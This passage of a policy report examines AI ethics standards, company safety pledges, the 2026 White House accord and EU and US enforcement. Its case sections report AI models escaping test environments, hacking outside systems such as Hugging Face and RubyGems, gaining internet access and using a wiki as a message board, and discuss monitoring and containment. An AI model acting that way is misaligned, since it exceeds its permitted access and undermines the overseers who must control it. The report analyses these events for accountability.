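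5. Throughout the project, the team keeps a *value register*, a record that links each requirement to the value behind it and explains the decisions.

An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues faced a privacy problem that suits this process. His manager wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning off tracking whenever a phone left the work site. The table develops his idea with invented figures.

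| Stage | Entry in the value register |
|---|---|
| People affected | Employees, their families and the managers who need to know who is on site |
| Value at risk | Privacy: the employer could follow an employee home or to a doctor |
| Ethical requirement | The employer must not learn where employees are when they are away from the site |
| System requirement | The app must not store or send any location more than 50 metres outside the site boundary |
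| Test | Carry phones out of the site 300 times, sometimes with a weak signal or after a restart, then inspect the phones, the data they sent and the company's server |
| Pass mark | No stored or transmitted location from beyond the 50-metre margin |

The margin allows for errors in satellite positioning. The test needs many trips because a short one could miss a rare fault. If the app failed on 1% of trips, the chance of 300 trips without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Completing 300 trips without a failure is therefore good evidence that the app fails on fewer than 1% of trips, provided the test trips resemble real ones.

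If the company also used the locations to train an AI model, the team would need a second requirement covering the training data, because deleting a record from the server does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

The engineer's manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the proposal as too much work. The engineer resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Under IEEE 7000, the register should show which value lost its protection and why, so that a later manager could find the decision even after a reorganisation. The process would also have raised the issue before the design was settled, when a change would probably have taken less work. But the engineer would have had no veto, and managers could still have accepted the risk.

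### ISO/IEC 42001: a system that auditors can certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to an organisation instead of a single project. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks through which an organisation controls its work on AI. A company that adopts it has to:

1. decide which products and activities the system covers;
2. adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide trained staff and other resources;
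3. assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society;
4. choose safeguards, compare them with the standard's list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out;
5. apply the safeguards and keep records;
6. monitor the results, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the system;
7. correct failures and repeat the cycle.

An outside certification body can then examine the records, interview staff and issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years with yearly checks. The company normally pays for the certification. These requirements address some of the obstacles that employees describe. Named responsibilities make it harder for every team to assume that another has checked a product, and internal audits would fill a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most frontier safety frameworks.

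However, the certificate covers the management system, so a certified company can still release a biased or dangerous model. The standard sets no general pass mark for fairness or safety. A company may also certify only part of its business, so buyers need to check what the certificate covers.

### Evidence that the standards change products

There is little public evidence that either standard changes products. A completed value register shows that a team considered privacy, and a certificate shows that an auditor found the required procedures, but neither shows what the product would have been like without the standard. Certified companies may also have been better organised before they applied, the same selection effect that complicated the research on Responsible Care.

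Deng and colleagues warn that regulation can lead to *symbolic compliance*, a form of decoupling. They cite research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating formal safeguards. Courts treated these safeguards as evidence of diligence even where employers' practices had not changed. An AI certificate could also be taken as evidence of diligence if customers and regulators accept it without testing the product.

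A company with many product teams could run a better test by randomly assigning half of them to use IEEE 7000 while the others kept their usual process. Outside testers could then examine every product without knowing which process its team had used. For privacy, the testers could count the products that collected unnecessary data. The company should also record how many ethical requirements each team dropped before launch and who approved the decision.

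## Case reports of promises under pressure

Interviews and surveys describe the obstacles developers usually face, while case reports cover rarer moments when keeping a particular promise would have meant losing money, time or a customer. A well-documented case can show whether the company kept the promise, broke it, reinterpreted a word in it or rewrote it beforehand, but not how often each of these happens. Journalists write about pledges that companies drop and hardly ever about safety reports published on the promised day, so any collection of cases will overrepresent broken promises.

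### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, under pressure from its employees, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google had just decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the time that the company would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

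The pledge seems to have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it also lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The second reason makes it hard to know how much Google gave up for its principles.

Over the next six years the pledge became harder to keep. Microsoft and Amazon sold cloud services to the US military, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some defence work. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change in a company blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the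 list, Google promised appropriate human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Human rights groups and some employees objected, but nobody could hold Google to the old text. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, with similar awards to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The award shows that Google had a market to gain, although it does not show that the company has built a weapon.

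The replacement is also harder to check. Any reader of the 2018 list could have recognised a contract to build a weapon as a breach, but under the 2025 wording a critic would have to argue about whether the oversight was "appropriate". Google could also delete its pledge instead of breaking it.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google read its promises on safety reporting narrowly, though it did not withdraw them. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and under the Seoul commitments it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out those commitments. In early 2025 it was releasing models quickly to catch up with OpenAI. On 25 March it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card.

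Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days later, and added more detail at the end of the month. It explained the delay by saying that the March release was "experimental". The company said it had tested the model for safety before releasing it and had always meant to publish the documentation once the model became generally available.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked Google to define deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to disclose which outside bodies had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers, and the company faced no penalty.

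The disagreement was largely about whether releasing a model to the public as "experimental" counts as deploying it. The Seoul text does not settle the point, so Google's reading is possible, but it defeats much of the purpose of a safety report. People can misuse a model whatever its release is called, and customers need to know its limits while they are using it.

The case also shows that systematic scores of company records can miss delays in publication. A researcher who checked at the end of 2025 would have found Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the card was missing for the first three weeks, when outsiders knew least about the model.

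### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both began with promises to stop under certain conditions. Both later made their restraint depend partly on what other developers do.

| Company | Original promise | Later version | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind the model's abilities | February 2026 (version 3.0): no general promise to pause alone | A promise to delay applies mainly where Anthropic judges that it has a significant lead |
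| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing any rated above "high" | April 2025 (version 2): may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival | The rival must have released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic faced several pressures. Its rivals were advancing quickly, and the government action it had hoped to encourage by example had moved slowly. Tests were also less conclusive than its policy had assumed, so the company might be unable to prove that a model was either dangerous or safe. Anthropic also doubted that any company could put strong enough safeguards in place by itself for the highest levels of risk.

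Anthropic said it dropped the promise because pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. By the same logic, a company in the race models is reluctant to be the only one testing. In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure through a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. METR's 2026 reviews are one result.

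Anthropic can fairly say that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one it would not keep, because outsiders then know what to expect. It can also point out that its 2023 policy influenced others, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. But every developer can make the same argument against pausing alone. If they all accept it, a pause would require an agreement among them or a law.

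Under its own clause, OpenAI would have to meet four conditions before lowering a safeguard. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stricter than the rival's. Outsiders could most easily check the public announcement, while OpenAI itself assesses the other three conditions. The clause may change, because Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company was revising its policies.

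A company that gives up one promise may still keep another, even when it loses significant business as a result. Two days after Anthropic published version 3.0, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Pentagon demand to lift two limits on military use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The two limits were narrow, and Anthropic could keep them without falling behind in research, whereas a pause would have affected everything it did. That may be part of why it defended the limits and not the pause.

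### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI provided the clearest evidence in 2026 that a leading developer will sometimes stop work. Under the Seoul commitments, it had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. By the summer, its record on this promise was poor. Its models had hacked outside systems during testing, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times later obtained company emails about the months before that incident. According to Duball's summary of them in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

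On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It took a longer list of measures after a second incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

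Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the explanation on television the next day: "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." He said the company needed to be able to make very confident claims about safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions.

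OpenAI changed how it builds and tests its systems as a result. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes are better evidence than a new policy document, although the description is OpenAI's own.

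It is less clear how much credit the earlier promises deserve. The Seoul promise was meant to make developers act before models escaped their test environments, but the pauses came afterward. OpenAI was also facing public anger, a lawsuit and the prospect of regulation, any of which could have led it to stop. The pauses did set the company back, but only to a limited extent. Basu notes that on 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI launched a wide range of new products at its developer conference, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at the time.

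Still, OpenAI stopped while its rivals were free to continue. A company concerned only with its next release would have been reluctant to do that. The pauses are some evidence that one developer can hold back despite competition, at least for a week or two after a serious failure.

### Resignations and replies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) covers the resignation and also reports the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking personally, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Both men took the long-term danger seriously, but they appear to have disagreed about whether working at Anthropic was a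 responsible answer to it.

The second case bears more directly on promises. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that show outsiders what OpenAI has tested, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

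The emails about rushed testing support Robinson's complaint, and the pause that ended on 1 October supports OpenAI's reply. The two accounts may describe different periods, if the company hurried before its models caused harm and became more careful afterwards. An outsider would need internal records from both periods to know how far the culture had changed.

Two departures are weak evidence of what the thousands who stayed think. Their silence is not strong evidence of satisfaction either, because they have salaries and shares to protect. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many did so, the companies would lose credibility, and perhaps staff they could not replace. But responsible AI work has often depended on particular individuals, so the companies could also lose the people most likely to object to a release.

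### The White House Joint Commitment

The incidents of 2026 led to a new promise. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures. On 21 September, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not join the call, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

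Eight days later, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text of fewer than 400 words formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, the accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

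| Layer | What the company undertakes | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking other systems | Which test results are too dangerous to accept |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
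| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have someone independent assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, and what they may see and publish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | What to tell the public |

*Alignment* here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. None of the four layers deals with fairness or privacy, so the accord covers only part of what the older agreements call AI ethics. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

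Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also signed. More than thirty people attended the White House lunch where they agreed on the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were there, but neither company signed. Two weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's own proposals for strengthening safety across the industry (AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

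The companies largely wrote the promise themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support from other guests and, with administration officials, helped shape the text. This may explain how six competitors agreed within about a week, and it helps to explain why they agreed to so little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

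The accord goes further than some of the earlier frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including all six signers, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only six of the twelve did not sign the accord, so at least one signer must have had no published commitment to internal audit, and the second layer adds something for that company.

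Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty and no stated way to hold a company liable for a breach. Musk described it as the companies "grading each other's homework", and Amodei called it "a start". Trump also told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that could treat a company's broken promise as a deceptive practice.

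### Supporters and critics of the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

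Even a weak accord could be an improvement if the realistic alternative in September 2026 was no federal commitment at all. Congress was deadlocked, Trump opposed federal legislation, and Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

Critics reply that weak promises can take the place of strong rules. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the harm from developers' unsafe decisions, because that harm falls on the public. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he thinks companies cannot simply ignore such codes, especially while calls for regulation are growing. On this view, the accord has some force, mostly from the threat of a law.

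The most specific criticism concerns the third layer. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes outside assessment but points out that the accord does not specify who may carry it out, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls. It could also agree a scope that excludes the main dangers, then present the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

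Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI audits, as the article discloses. Strict accreditation rules would probably bring firms like Schellman more work and keep out some cheaper competitors, so Desai's proposed remedies, including minimum qualifications and independent review of assessors' work, deserve some caution. Readers can confirm the gap in the clause itself, which calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining the term.

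The clause has a second weakness, which even an excellent auditor could not fix. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating "as intended", but the company decides what it intends. For example, a developer could set its monitoring system to flag a model only on its tenth attempt to break into another network. If the system reliably flagged the tenth attempt, the control would work as intended, even though the first nine went unreported. The accord gives the auditor no basis for failing a company whose rules are too lax, as long as the company follows them.

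### The dates set in December

In September the accord had no timetable. Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and the job went to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) takes these dates from a White House statement.

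| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

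The commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still describes the accord as nonbinding. But a date makes a promise much easier to check. A company that has not announced a roadmap by New Year's Day has missed the deadline and cannot blame vague wording. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework also had a date, and outsiders could name the companies that missed it.

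The last item is weaker than the others, because a company that holds no board meeting can still say it aimed to. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. The order is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the internal standards that the auditors would presumably check. An auditor that starts early could help improve the standards, but would then be assessing its own advice, which is one of the conflicts Desai describes.

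Companies can meet most of these deadlines with an appointment or an announcement, so a good record in January would be only modest evidence that they had changed how they build AI. The terms of the auditors' contracts would be better evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic took weeks, and the company redacted much of the evidence. If the new contracts give auditors enough time, access to models before release and the right to publish criticism, the companies will have accepted a check that no company promised in the twelve safety frameworks.

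## What happens when a promise becomes law

A company that misses one of the deadlines in the White House accord risks embarrassment but no fine. Law can add a penalty in three ways. A statute can require what companies used to promise. A statute can also let a company write its own policy and penalise the company for breaking it. Finally, authorities can treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer laws that are much older than modern AI.

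| Route | Main example | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty set by statute | The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| A duty to keep one's own policy | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| A ban on deceiving customers | The Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

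### From promise to duty in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. With some exceptions for open-source models, a developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model falls in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

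Several of the duties closely follow what companies promised the White House in 2023.

| Promise to the White House | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Attack models deliberately to find failures | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it |
| Secure model weights | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack |
| Share information about risks | Report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay" |
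| Report publicly on abilities and limits | Give documentation to the authorities on request, and to companies that build on the model |

When Wang and colleagues scored the first two promises, they gave no credit for undocumented work. A regulator that can demand internal documents can check whether a company that disclosed nothing did the work. But the public may learn less, because most of the information in the last row goes to officials and business customers.

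The Act is worded almost as broadly as the promises. A *code of practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this another way, as Meta chose to do. Where the Act says "without undue delay", the code gives a signatory five days to send its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

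Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

### The powers in force since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored these duties. It gained that power and several others on 2 August 2026.

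| Article | What the Commission can do | What happened under voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The company chose what to disclose |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | Outsiders tested a model if the company let them |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The company decided whether to stop |
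| 101 | Impose fines | Nobody could |

The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can fine a developer that has broken no safety rule, for example for giving incomplete or misleading answers or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). METR had to accept that Anthropic could redact its findings and drop a planned check. The Commission could fine a developer for withholding the same material, though it would not necessarily publish what it received.

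Under Article 93, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may also open a formal dialogue with a developer before the Commission orders anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter (European Commission's *Article 93*). The company still helps write its own obligation, as the six signatories did at the White House, but it negotiates with an authority that can take its product off the market.

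### The first four months

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the approach before August as very cooperative. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on safety and security, and on copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
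|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends requests to more than 30 developers |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it could recall models "in extreme cases" |
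| October | The AI Office sends formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more detail |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both could open in December or January |

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in contact, and both voluntarily handed over documents after their models' break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and used its formal powers. This is the closest case so far to a direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, because the companies and incidents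 are the same. But the replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the formal requests added to what the companies had already disclosed.

The November questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

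Developers have not always obeyed the law. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the required report. The duty to report already applied in May, but the power to fine did not, so a legal duty could be as easy to neglect as a promise. Some developers had also failed to publish the compulsory summary of their training data.

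By 6 December the Commission had announced no fine, order or recall in these cases. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Staffing will limit how many models the Commission can examine closely. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. If all 36 people did nothing else, they could run about fourteen studies of that size at once, enough for fewer than half of the developers that received requests in August. The Commission can hire outside experts, and it has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers that may help it choose where to look.

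### Models that cause harm before release

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. On that reading, the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model, even one that breaks into a real company's computers.

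The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The practical argument for this view is that a safety duty that began only at release would come too late for a model that can leave its test environment. But a court has to interpret the text the legislators passed, and they may not have had such a model in mind when they wrote the exemption.

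The outcome also affects the Seoul promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". If the Commission's view prevails, officials will be able to judge whether an assessment was adequate. Otherwise, much of what a developer does before release will still depend on its own policy.

Even an undisputed power to withdraw a model may do little about the developer's next model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond to an order by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would change how the company works, and it resembles what OpenAI did voluntarily after its September pause.

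### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's lighter law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the company decides how strict to be.

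The law addresses two weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found in voluntary frameworks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so it could no longer quietly change "will" to "may". Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

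Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that its framework required. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It described the wording as ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide.

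New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These sums are tiny beside the EU's. For a company with a yearly turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be:

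| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $3 billion | 3% |
| New York, repeated violation | $3 million | 0.003% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.001% |

For someone who earns $50,000 a year, the same shares would be $1,500, $1.50 and 50 cents.

The testing game illustrates what such fines can deter. Suppose the company would earn an extra $200 million by skipping promised tests and releasing a model early. In California, it would still be $199 million ahead after paying the maximum fine for one violation, even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of receiving it was above one in fifteen. Real fines are usually below the maximum, and EU law requires them to be proportionate. California prosecutors might count each missed test as a separate violation, but they would need 3,000 violations to reach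 the EU's $3 billion maximum.

The company can lose money, and evidence that emerges in court can also damage its reputation. A judge's finding that the company ignored its own safety policy would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation.

Such a law also makes ambitious promises riskier. A developer that promises ten outside tests and completes nine has broken its framework, while a rival that promises two and completes both has not. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause alone. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but lawyers advising developers now have a reason to recommend "may" over "will". A legal minimum would reduce this problem by requiring every developer to make certain promises.

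### Broken promises as deception

Older consumer law can cover promises that no AI statute does. Under US federal law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. States have similar laws. Three cases show how these laws apply to claims about AI.

| Company | What it told customers | What the authority alleged | Result |
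|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (FTC, 2021) | Face recognition was off unless users turned it on; the company deleted photos when users closed their accounts | It was on by default for most users, and the company kept the photos | The company had to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures |
| IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software (FTC, 2024) | The software had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked the evidence to support the claim | It may not make such claims without reliable testing |
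| Pieces Technologies, a maker of hospital software (Texas, 2024) | Severe errors occurred less than once in 100,000 outputs | The figure was probably inaccurate | It agreed to explain its accuracy measures and warn of risks; it denied wrongdoing |

Everalbum's case had the most direct effect on software, because the company had to destroy models it had built from the photos. IntelliVision's order concerned fairness, a value that the frontier safety laws hardly touch. The order guaranteed more honest advertising, but the company could comply by deleting its fairness claim from its website instead of making its software fairer.

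None of the three companies paid a fine. The FTC normally obtains an order first, which, like the EU's formal dialogue, turns a public promise into a specific obligation. It can then seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

Deception law fits the promises of frontier developers less well. The Seoul text is so flexible that a company could often argue, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it kept its promise. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Google did with its list of forbidden uses, and later customers have not been misled. A court might also doubt whether people choose a chatbot because its maker promised governments that it would test its models for biological weapons risks. The law is strongest where the promise concerns something the customer receives,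 such as privacy or accuracy.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

### A lawsuit that relies on the companies' warnings

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the groups rely on California consumer law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

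The groups are asking for much more than Everalbum's customers got. In an ordinary deception case, a court can order a company to stop doing something that contradicts what it said. Here the executives described the danger openly and carried on, so their warnings are mainly evidence that the companies knew the risk. A judge may hesitate to halt an industry on that basis when the state legislature recently considered the same risks and chose only to require published frameworks. California's main unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a catastrophe that has not happened.

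If such suits succeed, executives may warn the public less. SB 53 limits how much they could withhold, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release a new frontier model.

### When an agreement on safety may break the law

Companies may also face lawsuits under competition law for making promises together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

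US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and executives who support the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. The subscribers' claim looks weak if their only evidence is speeches. It would be much stronger if companies agreed on a common limit on the speed of AI development, the remedy drawn from the race models.

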